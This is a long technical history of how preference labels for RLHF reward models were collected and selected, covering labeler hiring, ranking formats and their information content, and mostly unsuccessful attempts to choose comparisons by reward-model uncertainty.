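The reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for collecting labels in batches do not explain why the comparisons in each batch should be chosen at random. They described batched collection as "a well-studied setting for active learning techniques", which favors choosing comparisons selectively. The labels are used only to train the reward model, by ordinary supervised learning, so a team could have the policy write a large pool of responses and apply any existing method for choosing an informative batch, such as those based on entropy or on the size of the expected training update. Ziegler and colleagues cite several such methods but report no test of them.

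Random selection predated the change to batches. The live system already drew prompts from the dataset and responses from the current policy, regardless of how unsure the reward model was about them. The longer deadlines that come with batches remove one obstacle to adaptive selection, because a team can spend hours scoring a large pool of candidates without leaving labelers idle.

The team doesn't say why it didn't select adaptively in the first place. Two of its members, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2018 Atari project that dropped ensemble selection. That experience may have discouraged them, but they recommended active learning, which suggests they hadn't given up on the idea.

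Adaptive selection could still make quality control harder in a way that Ziegler and colleagues don't discuss. Selection rules tend to favor close calls, on which even careful people disagree. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest. By the same rough standard as before, catching someone who clicks at random takes about 19 easy comparisons or about 90 hard ones. A vendor could keep testing its workers with easy comparisons while the rest of the batch was hard, but workers might then learn to recognize the tests, as they could late in a live run in 2019.

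## 2020 to 2022: Contract labelers rank several responses per prompt

Batches with relaxed deadlines let companies run labeling like other contract work, with hiring, training and steady hours. Three projects from these years show how they did it. OpenAI ran two, the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT project of Ouyang and colleagues. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the third, in which Anthropic trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

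Such detailed accounts are rare. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models. The companies mostly disclosed the form of the labeling task but said little about how they selected and trained labelers or chose prompts.

### Who did the labeling

| | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
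| Labelers | No count; the paper thanks 36 by name | About 40 | About 20 supplied 80% of the early data |
| Hired through | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Upwork, Scale AI | Mechanical Turk, Upwork |
| Pay | By the hour | Not stated | Per task on Mechanical Turk, by the hour on Upwork |
| Preparation | Paid training with feedback | Screening test, then training | Light vetting of writing |
| Agreement | 73%, labeler with researcher | 73%, labeler with labeler | 63%, labeler with researcher |
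| Time per item | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Source of prompts | Reddit posts | 80% customers, 20% labelers | Labelers, during a chat |
| Responses shown | 2 | 4 to 9 | 2 |

The 73% figure for summaries is an average over the whole training set, and the 77% in the earlier comparison with 2019 comes from a subset. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 samples, which the team suspected were unrepresentative.

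OpenAI screened candidates to label data for InstructGPT by having them flag sensitive text, rank responses and write answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. They also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to check whether other people would like the finished model. These labelers agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened labelers did. So the test didn't obviously make labelers more consistent, though its main purpose was to find people who would notice harmful content.

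Anthropic did far less checking. The team guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges, so it spot-checked labelers' writing and never filtered labelers by agreement. It hoped that varied data from many conversations would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Labelers agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time, against 50% by chance, yet the assistant was much better than the model it started from. Like the filtering results from the summarization project, this weakens the case for strict quality control.

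None of the papers reports how long a judgment took, but the one on summaries allows a rough estimate. Its roughly 65,000 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours", or about two to nine minutes each if the total was between 2,000 and 10,000 hours. In that time, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. InstructGPT's labeling page showed a running clock, so OpenAI probably had timings for that project too.

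### How the teams chose what to label

None of the three papers describes using the reward model's uncertainty to choose prompts or pairs, though the teams made other choices that shaped the data.

For the summaries, the researchers kept only posts from parts of Reddit that a general reader would understand, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. They had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare, and wrote that they "chose what seemed best at the time". In the final dataset, about 44% of comparisons compared a model's summary with the one the Reddit user had written. About 18% included a summary that an earlier reward model had scored highest among between 8 and 512 candidates. The team was therefore already using the reward model to select text for labelers, but it selected for high scores without considering how uncertain those scores were.

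At Anthropic, labelers chatted with the assistant about whatever they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate red-teaming task, which supplied about 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, labelers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse of the two. Red teaming resembles adaptive selection in that people look for places where the current model fails. But it doesn't require an uncertainty estimate, and a failure the reward model already scores correctly may improve it little.

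Two of the teams also discarded close comparisons. Anthropic's labelers marked how strongly they preferred a response, and the team left out those with the weakest preference. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs from training. Neither paper explains the choice. A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% would send labelers more of the kind of pairs these teams discarded. Since low-confidence labels had helped in the summarization project, some of the discarded judgments may have been useful.

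### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic collected its data in three stages, each with a better model writing the responses.

| Stage | What labelers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if it had seen examples of good assistant behavior | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, usually showing the best of 16 candidates by reward model score | 52,000 | 2,000 |
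| Online | Policies trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The last stage ran for about five weeks, so each update added roughly 4,400 new comparisons. The team mixed them with the old data, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave the new policy to labelers. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team kept several versions in use at once.

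Bai and colleagues then tested whether the fresh data had helped. Labelers clearly preferred the final policy to one trained only on the first two stages, but the final policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only base data, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on data from every stage.

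Only a third of the second policy's data came from the weekly updates, so rejection sampling may explain much of the difference. The team also thought its labelers had probably improved during the project, which would favor the later data. With one training run of each kind, chance could also account for part of the difference. Still, the result agrees with the 2019 comparison of live and offline summaries, though it provides no evidence about which of the new responses to label.

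The updates made the comparisons harder. The final reward model predicted labelers' choices correctly 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. If they are right, a team that keeps improving its policy will get more close comparisons even from random sampling, and will have less need for a rule for selecting them.

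### Keeping 40 people busy

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume that a comparison takes five minutes, which is within the two-to-nine-minute range implied by the summarization project. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, or just over four years for one person working 40 hours a week without a holiday. Forty people could finish in a little over five weeks, provided they always had something to label.

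At five minutes per comparison, 40 labelers complete 480 comparisons an hour. Labelers paid by the hour are also paid while they wait, so ten idle minutes per hour would raise the labor cost of each label by a fifth. Labelers paid per task lose income instead. Anthropic's labelers pointed out that the rejection-sampling models were slower to respond, and the team raised their pay. A selection rule that generated and scored several candidate pairs at each turn of a chat would cause a similar delay. With stored prompts, a team can generate and score the pairs before the shift starts.

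Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput", even though majority votes were more reliable. When three people labeled the same comparison, their majority choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label. A rough calculation supports the decision to use single labels. A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the researchers' choice counts as correct, a single label carries about 0.145 bits and a majority vote about 0.22. Three labels on three different comparisons therefore carry 0.43 bits, about twice as much as three labels on the same one. But single labels make it harder to tell whether uncertainty comes from noise in the labels (aleatoric) or from too little data (epistemic).

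High throughput also depends on stable instructions. People work faster once they have learned a standard, and changing it can change which response wins. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first during InstructGPT's training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful but slightly false answer could win under the first instruction and lose under the second, so a reward model trained on both sets of labels would learn an inconsistent standard.

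Managers also need items that are comparable from week to week. Stiennon and colleagues worried that labelers' standards would drift, so they put some comparisons between human-written summaries and a fixed model's summaries in most batches. The win rate stayed about constant, which suggested that the labelers' standards had too. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, and found that labelers adjusted their scores as the policy changed.

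Agreement scores are harder to interpret when labelers' items are less comparable. Labelers at Anthropic reviewed one another's conversations, but those who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their comparisons were harder. Frequent model updates also made the comparisons "a moving target." Adaptive selection would probably cause the same problem. If agreement fell, a manager might not know whether the labelers had become careless or the responses in each pair had become harder to tell apart.

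The need for comparable items makes adaptive selection less convenient but doesn't rule it out. In the summarization project, between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. A team could choose these shared questions at random, use them to check the labelers, and select the rest adaptively.

Saving labels was still worthwhile despite the high throughput. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If a selection rule had made each label as informative as two random ones, the team could have achieved that gain with the same number of labels, or trained an equally accurate reward model with half as many. At five minutes per label, halving the number would have saved about 2,700 hours of work.

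### Getting more from each prompt

A simpler way to save labelers' time is to show them more responses to each prompt. The 2019 labelers saw four responses at a time and picked only the best one, whereas InstructGPT's labelers saw four to nine and ranked them all.

Each of K responses can be paired with K − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

K(K − 1) / 2

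A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. But the number of pairs overstates how much information the labeler has provided. K responses can be ordered in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways, so a ranking without ties can carry at most log2(K!) bits. That is 1 bit for two responses, 4.6 for four and 18.5 for nine. A ranking reaches this maximum only if every order was equally likely beforehand and the labeler makes no mistakes. Picking the best of four, as labelers did in 2019, can carry at most 2 bits.

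Suppose a labeler needs 60 seconds to read a prompt and 30 seconds for each response. These made-up times show how the format affects an hour's work.

| Responses | Time per prompt | Prompts per hour | Pairs per hour | Most bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 seconds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 180 seconds | 20 | 120 | 92 |
| 9 | 330 seconds | 11 | 393 | 201 |

For the same reading time, ranking nine responses instead of two yields 13 times as many pairs and raises the ceiling on information by a factor of 6.7. Most of the gain comes from comparing each response with eight others, and a smaller part from reading the prompt once instead of 36 times. Even if reading the prompt took no time, ranking nine would raise the ceiling about fourfold. This matters for InstructGPT because half its prompts were no longer than 64 tokens, or about 50 words. In the 2019 summarization tasks, the posts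 and articles ran to 500 tokens, so reading the prompt was a much larger share of the work.

The table doesn't include the time spent ordering the responses. Sorting nine items can require 19 pairwise decisions even with the best possible method, while sorting four can require 5. If each decision takes ten seconds, the hourly ceiling for ranking nine is still 4.6 times that for judging single pairs.

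### Why 36 pairs are worth less than 36 comparisons

If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Comparing three responses in separate pairs can produce eight different sets of results, but there are only six ways to rank them. With nine responses, the 36 separate comparisons can produce about 69 billion sets of results, while there are 362,880 possible rankings.

Errors in pairs from the same ranking are also correlated. A labeler who misses a false claim in one of nine responses may rank that response too high and get several of the 36 pairs wrong. If different people each compared one pair, on different prompts, one person's oversight would usually affect only one comparison.

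This dependence made the reward model overfit. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and after a single pass the model fit its training examples closely but predicted new ones worse. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same response eight times. The team had separately found that repeating the data caused overfitting.

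To fix this, they kept all the pairs from a prompt together:

1. The reward model scores each of the K responses once.
2. The usual loss is computed for every pair from those scores.
3. The average over the pairs becomes the loss for that prompt.
4. The model's weights change once for the whole group of prompts in the batch.

For one prompt, the loss is

loss = (2 / (K(K − 1))) × the sum over all pairs of −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_higher − r_lower))) )

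where r_higher is the score of the response that the labeler ranked higher. Because the loss is an average, a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four, even though it has six times as many pairs. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. With this change, the reward model no longer overfit, and it predicted labelers' choices on new data much better.

Keeping the pairs together also saved computation. The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, needed one forward pass per response, or nine passes for the longest rankings. Ouyang and colleagues calculated that treating the pairs separately would take 36 passes. A plain implementation would take 72, because it would score both responses afresh in every pair. Keeping the pairs together therefore cut the number of passes for the longest rankings at least fourfold.

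Counting pairs can also make one dataset look much larger than another. Ranking responses to InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team removed ties. Anthropic had 162,000 comparisons, but people made nearly all of them one at a time.

### Fatigue, middle ranks and fewer prompts

Ranking nine responses is demanding, and InstructGPT's labelers first had to score each response from 1 to 7 and answer a series of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. In a survey, 6 of 19 labelers agreed that the work was repetitive, although 18 found it enjoyable. The survey was voluntary, so those who liked the job least may not have replied.

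OpenAI didn't publish agreement rates by the number of responses ranked, so there is no direct evidence on whether long rankings made people careless. The overall agreement rate of 73% is close to the 72% among the summarization labelers, who judged only two responses at a time. The tasks were different, but if fatigue had badly damaged the rankings, agreement would probably have been lower.

Labelers are likely to be least reliable in the middle of a ranking, where responses tend to be closer in quality than at the ends. Suppose the scores of nine responses follow a bell curve, with a spread that matches the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler has about a 70% chance of ordering the best two correctly, and about a 60% chance with the fourth and fifth. Because these middle pairs are near-ties, they can be informative if labelers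 read them carefully. If a tired labeler orders them carelessly, they only add noise, but the loss still weights them the same as every other pair.

Labelers also get through fewer prompts when they rank more responses to each. At the made-up times above, a labeler covers 30 prompts an hour with two responses each, but only 11 with nine. A team that wants its data to cover many topics may prefer two responses per prompt.

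One experiment suggests that ranking more responses for fewer prompts can be worthwhile, at least for short rankings. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) compares three ways of spending the same number of annotations, counting each response as one annotation. The first used N prompts with two responses each, the second two thirds as many prompts with three responses each, and the third half as many with four. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each dataset and had GPT-4 judge the results. Adding responses helped more than adding prompts. At 60 seconds per prompt and 30 per response, labeling four responses per prompt would also take a quarter less time than labeling two.

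But the experiment tested at most four responses per prompt, and each additional response probably helps less than the one before. The test prompts also came from only two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about how a model performs on topics missing from its training prompts.

### Ranking as an alternative to adaptive selection

None of these papers presents ranking as a substitute for adaptive selection. OpenAI's teams cited savings in labelers' time, and the 2019 team still recommended active learning, so any claim that ranking made selection unnecessary is an inference.

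The inference is plausible for choosing among responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy has written four responses and a selection rule picks the most informative pair. On the made-up times, comparing only that pair takes the labeler 120 seconds, while ranking all four takes 180. The pair is the better use of time only if it provides more than two thirds as much information as the full ranking, which includes that pair. The rule would also have to identify the right pair, whereas the ranking works even if the reward model's uncertainty estimates are useless.

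The argument doesn't extend to choosing prompts. Ranking nine answers to a question that the reward model already handles well is still largely a waste, and it costs more than comparing two. A team could choose prompts by uncertainty and then have labelers rank several responses to each, but none of the three projects reports trying this. Its success would depend on whether the reward model's uncertainty estimates identify the prompts it has yet to learn from.

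## 2022: Uncertainty estimates fail to beat random sampling

In March 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving published what was, as far as they knew, the first attempt to use a language model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. They found no significant benefit over random sampling. Gleave was an intern at DeepMind, and Irving had worked on both the 2018 Atari project and the 2019 live labeling system.

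This result is evidence about how much companies were giving up by choosing random batches, but it can't be why they chose them. OpenAI had adopted batches by 2020, and its InstructGPT paper appeared in the same month as Gleave and Irving's.

### An ensemble built from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving hoped to make datasets smaller and better. They argued that the 2019 labelers had rewarded copied summaries because they were short of time, and that a team needing fewer labels could collect each one with more care. To estimate uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of reward models, building each one in four steps:

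1. Copy the weights of a pretrained language model, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher.
2. Replace its final layer with a new one that outputs a single score and starts from random weights.
3. Toss a coin for each comparison in the training data and give it a weight of 2 or 0, so that each model learns from a different half.
4. Train the whole network on the weighted comparisons.

The members start as identical copies except for their final layers. The only other difference between them is which half of the data each one trains on.

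They tested three rules for choosing pairs:

- **Least confident prediction.** Pick the pair with a predicted probability nearest 50%.
- **Thompson sampling.** Pick one member of the ensemble at random, then take the item to which that member gives the highest score.
- **Maximum variance.** Pick the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most, much as in 2017.

Thompson sampling was an odd fit. It comes from problems where the aim is to find the best option while learning, so it favors high scores, whereas Gleave and Irving measured how accurately the reward model predicted new choices. It also compares scores across different Reddit posts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues noted in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so the highest score among several posts may partly reflect an arbitrary constant.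 The other two rules use only those gaps.

### 4,096 labels, each chosen from 16 candidates

The test used 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected for its 2020 project. Gleave and Irving hid the labels, drew 16 comparisons at random, used the rule being tested to choose one, and revealed its label. They repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. They ran each rule five times with different random seeds, using reward models with 417 million parameters.

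None of the three rules significantly outperformed random choice on the 50,719 test comparisons. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate set of comparisons between news summaries.

However, the test could probably have detected only a very large gain. When Gleave and Irving trained the same model on the full dataset, it predicted 61.8% of the labelers' choices, with a margin of error of 3 points over five runs. If the runs in the selection test varied as much, a rule needed a lead of about 3.5 points over random choice to be significantly better. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 points. At that rate, a 3.5-point gain is worth about nine times as many labels, so the test could easily have missed a rule that made each label as useful as two random ones. This is a rough estimate because the 1.1-point figure comes from larger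 models. Still, the first experiment is only weak evidence that selection saves no labels.

### Testing the estimates against an oracle

The rules might have failed for any of three reasons. The uncertainty estimates might be poor, the rules might use good estimates badly, or all the comparisons might be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to check the estimates themselves:

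1. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They called this model the oracle.
2. They drew simulated labels from it. If the oracle gave the first summary a 70% chance, the label favored that summary 70% of the time.
3. They trained an ensemble on part of the data with these simulated labels.
4. For each test pair, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's.
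5. They checked whether the pairs with the highest variance were also the ones with the largest errors.

For step 4 they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the oracle gives the first summary probability q and the ensemble gives it p, then

error = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

An ensemble that predicts 50% has an error of 0.02 if the true figure is 60%, and 0.37 if it is 90%.

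The last step used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42. If you took two pairs at random and guessed that the one with the higher variance had the larger error, you would be right about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and about 62% at 0.36, assuming both quantities roughly follow bell curves. The estimates therefore contain only a little information about where the model is wrong.

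Resampling the data made no significant difference. Larger models and larger ensembles did somewhat better, and Gleave and Irving suggested that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. That seems unlikely. A variance computed from three members is very noisy, but one from 42 is typically within about a fifth of the value an unlimited number would give, so adding more would mostly measure the same disagreement more precisely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that averaging over a larger ensemble of reward models removes independent errors but keeps any error the members share.

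The oracle was also an imperfect stand-in for people. Reward models trained on the full dataset predicted only about 61% to 65% of human choices, depending on their size. Two labels drawn from such a model would match roughly 55% of the time, while the real labelers in the 2020 project matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the oracle's labels therefore reflects choices that a better model could have learned to predict. The oracle presumably also began from the same family of pretrained models as the ensemble. If so, the test can't reveal mistakes that the two share, and the correlation with errors in predicting real people's choices could be lower than 0.36.

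Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty estimates largely explained the failure. They doubted that the selection rule alone was responsible, because maximum variance had worked on most of the control tasks in 2017. But Irving's own 2018 project had found no gain from the same rule, which weakens their argument.

### Two pairs at 50%

The reward models' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when a model gave a summary a 70% chance, labelers chose it about 70% of the time. An example with made-up numbers shows how a model with accurate probabilities can still be poor at estimating its own errors.

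Suppose an ensemble predicts a 50% chance that a labeler will prefer the first summary in each of two pairs. In one pair, one summary is short and the other is thorough, and the ensemble has learned from many similar pairs that labelers split evenly. In the other pair, the summaries are of a post about beekeeping, a topic absent from the training data. Nine in ten labelers would prefer the same summary, but the ensemble can't predict which one.

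| | First pair: labelers disagree | Second pair: no data |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True share preferring summary A | 0.50 | 0.90 or 0.10 |
| Best prediction after one label for A | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Information in that label | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The least-confident rule ranks the two pairs equally, although the model would learn nothing from a label on the first. Gleave and Irving suspected that the rule had wasted labels on pairs like the first. Human disagreement varied a lot from pair to pair, and was often large enough to mask the uncertainty that more data could remove.

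A calibration check doesn't expose the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of each kind, and summary A is better in half of the beekeeping pairs. The ensemble predicts 50% for all 2,000. Labelers choose summary A in about 500 of the first 1,000 pairs and about 500 of the beekeeping pairs (450 where it is better and 50 where it is worse). That is about half overall, so the ensemble is well calibrated, even though its predictions for the beekeeping pairs are all off by 40 percentage points.

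Maximum variance should distinguish the two kinds, but only if the ensemble members' predictions about beekeeping differ. The table shows two ensembles of three models, each with predictions that average 50% for every pair.

| | First pair | Variance | Second pair | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members that differ widely | 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 | 0.082 |
| Members that are nearly alike | 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.0003 |

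The rule picks the beekeeping pair with the first ensemble, but with the second it mistakenly picks the pair on which labelers disagree. Resampling can cause this mistake. Members trained on different halves of the data reach slightly different answers where labels are plentiful but noisy. Where there are no labels, there is nothing to resample, and only the new final layers can make the members disagree.

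*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) partly attributes the problem to the training labels. It argues that a model's probabilities become less accurate because a summary that 51% of people prefer can receive the same label as one that 99% prefer. That can't be the main explanation for the 2022 result, because Gleave and Irving's models were trained on such labels and were still well calibrated.

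### Ensembles that differ in pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained model. In their view, a reward model that stays close to the pretrained model needs fewer labels, but the predictions of an ensemble of such models differ little. They proposed pretraining several language models instead of one.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested whether separate pretraining makes reward models more diverse. They pretrained five copies of T5, an earlier Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

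On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on both preference datasets. They differed much more on responses that one of them had picked as the best of several. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate those responses too, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower. Two models from different runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. The difference between runs persisted in larger models.

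So Gleave and Irving were right that shared pretraining hides disagreement. Separate pretraining also improved results when the researchers used the ensemble's average score to choose the best of several summaries. At the largest size, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. (A larger reward model judged the winners.)

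But even the separately pretrained models made some of the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, about half of its answers turned into lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the responses in the data. The ensemble and most of its members favored lists. Variance is low wherever all the members are wrong in the same way, so a rule that selects comparisons by variance would pass over the ones that could correct the mistake. The study didn't test whether the more diverse ensembles would choose better comparisons to label. And few companies would pretrain a large model several times to save on labels.

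It may be possible to get useful estimates with less compute. Later in 2022, Irving and a second DeepMind team reported a positive result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*. Osband, Asghari and colleagues attached a small extra network to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters. The extra network takes a random input, and the team estimated epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the output changed with that input. At each step, they scored 40 examples and trained on the 4 most uncertain.

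On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, this method needed about half as many labels to match training on randomly chosen data. When the team kept the extra network but chose examples at random, most of the benefit disappeared. Ensembles and dropout also saved labels, even though all the models started from the same pretrained BERT. On one large task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, choosing examples on which the model was nearly split between labels stopped improving results early. The team attributed this to noisy examples.

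This suggests that a shared pretrained model doesn't always ruin an ensemble. But the tasks did not involve preferences, and most of their questions have a correct answer, so fewer labels are wasted on examples a selection rule picks only because people disagree about them. The noise in people's preferences may have hurt selection in 2022 as much as shared pretraining did.

### Whether the fixed pool hid a gain

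Gleave and Irving warned that their set-up might understate the benefit of selection, because the rules could choose only among pairs that OpenAI had already collected, and newly generated pairs might be more informative. This caveat applies much less to the oracle test than to the selection test, because if high variance is a poor sign of error, it will also be a poor guide to new pairs.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues beat random sampling on the same Reddit comparisons Gleave and Irving had used, after adding a second score that favors prompts unlike those already chosen. They blame the 2022 failure partly on poor uncertainty estimates and partly on redundancy, because a rule that scores pairs one at a time can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Gleave and Irving drew 16 new random candidates for each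 choice, which should have limited the repetition, so redundancy is probably only part of the explanation.

Asghari and colleagues tested maximum variance on new pairs. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses, giving 120 pairs. The team attached 100 small networks to a shared language model and chose the pair on which their predictions varied most. Each small network had a partner with fixed random weights, and the model added their outputs. Training never changes the partners, so their random differences remain wherever there is no data to correct for them. In the beekeeping example, this would keep the networks' predictions from matching by default.

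One of their prompts asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". The team chose these examples before the networks had learned from any labels, so the disagreement came only from applying random networks to responses that differed. At that stage, the rule mostly finds responses that differ from each other, which may be useful in itself when a policy often writes the same answer twice.

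Asghari and colleagues report a large gain over choosing two of the 16 responses at random. This supports Gleave and Irving's caveat, but the gain may come from the better ensemble as much as from the new pairs, and the labeler was simulated. New pairs alone are not enough. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no gain over random choice with DPO on freshly written responses, although its selection rule used the policy's own probabilities rather than disagreement within an ensemble.

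### Reward-model uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare many more ways of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tests two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a statistical estimate based on a single final layer, using models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each method gives a range of plausible scores for a response. If the ranges for two responses don't overlap, the prediction of which is better counts as confident, and a method does well if its confident predictions are usually right.

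No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model's weights fixed did much better when the model had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. A company could start with such a public model, but *RewardUQ* didn't test whether the resulting estimates help choose comparisons. Scores also improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

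Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested whether uncertainty estimates can identify reliable scores. They trained reward models to predict ratings, then measured the average squared error on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. As a baseline, they measured the same error on a random half.

| Responses kept | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
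|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Most certain half, dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Most certain half, ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Most certain half, Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

All three methods beat the random half on every dataset. Ensembles were far better than dropout on UltraFeedback but worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a method that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. Each method also trains its own reward model, so some of the differences may come from better predictions instead of better uncertainty estimates.

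These numbers are much more encouraging than a correlation of 0.36, but they apply to a different problem. Pan and colleagues want to reduce the influence of unreliable scores while training a policy. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a score is unreliable because people disagree or because the model lacks data, and their method estimates the whole spread of likely ratings, which includes both. A team choosing what to label needs to separate the two. If it sent labelers the responses with the widest spread, it could end up paying for labels on responses that people disagree about, as happens with the least-confident rule.

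*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) uses a similarly named measure of how much a reward model's predicted preferences vary across pairs of responses to one prompt. If every prediction is near 50%, the prompt can produce only a small DPO update. The measure identifies prompts on which an existing reward model predicts strong preferences. It doesn't estimate the model's ignorance, and the model may already be accurate on those prompts.

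As of December 2026, uncertainty estimates are good enough to guide labeling in some settings, but a company can't yet adopt a standard method and expect to need fewer labels. The best evidence in their favor, from Asghari and colleagues, comes from a simulated labeler with consistent preferences. Melo and colleagues used real human labels, but needed a measure of prompt variety as well as uncertainty. None of these later studies had people label the selected pairs while the experiment was running. Before relying on its own estimates, a company could collect several labels on each of a few hundred random pairs and test whether the pairs with high estimated variance are the ones where its reward model's predictions are furthest from the labelers' actual split.

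## 2020 to 2023: Retraining between queries becomes expensive

Adaptive selection works best when the team keeps retraining the model that selects the comparisons. In 2017 this retraining took almost no compute, but by 2022 InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues write that frequent updates are "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of language models.

Updating after every label is expensive. Updating after every few thousand labels costs far less, and most of that cost is probably people's time.

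### What one round involves

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, describe a round with random selection, in which the team updates the policy and then collects labels on its responses to random prompts. An adaptive round has more steps:

1. The policy writes several candidate responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model, or an ensemble, scores them.
3. The selection rule picks the pairs to label.
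4. Labelers judge those pairs.
5. The team retrains the reward model, and often the policy too.
6. Someone checks that the new model is better than the old one.
7. The team loads the new model into the system that writes and scores the next candidates.

Adaptive selection therefore requires the team to write and score more candidates, and possibly to retrain more often.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight responses from the policy for each of 20,000 prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. It ranked the pairs by the difference between their two responses' scores, so each response had to be scored only once. The amount of scoring therefore grows with the number of responses, not the number of pairs.

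Every step became more expensive between the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT:

| Step | Robots and Atari, 2017 | Language models by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Clips of play that training produced anyway | Extra responses, written for the purpose |
| Scoring | About 5% more work for a tiny network | A pass through billions of parameters per response |
| Labeling | 3 to 5 seconds per pair | Minutes per pair |
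| Retraining | Continuous | Hours of GPU time |
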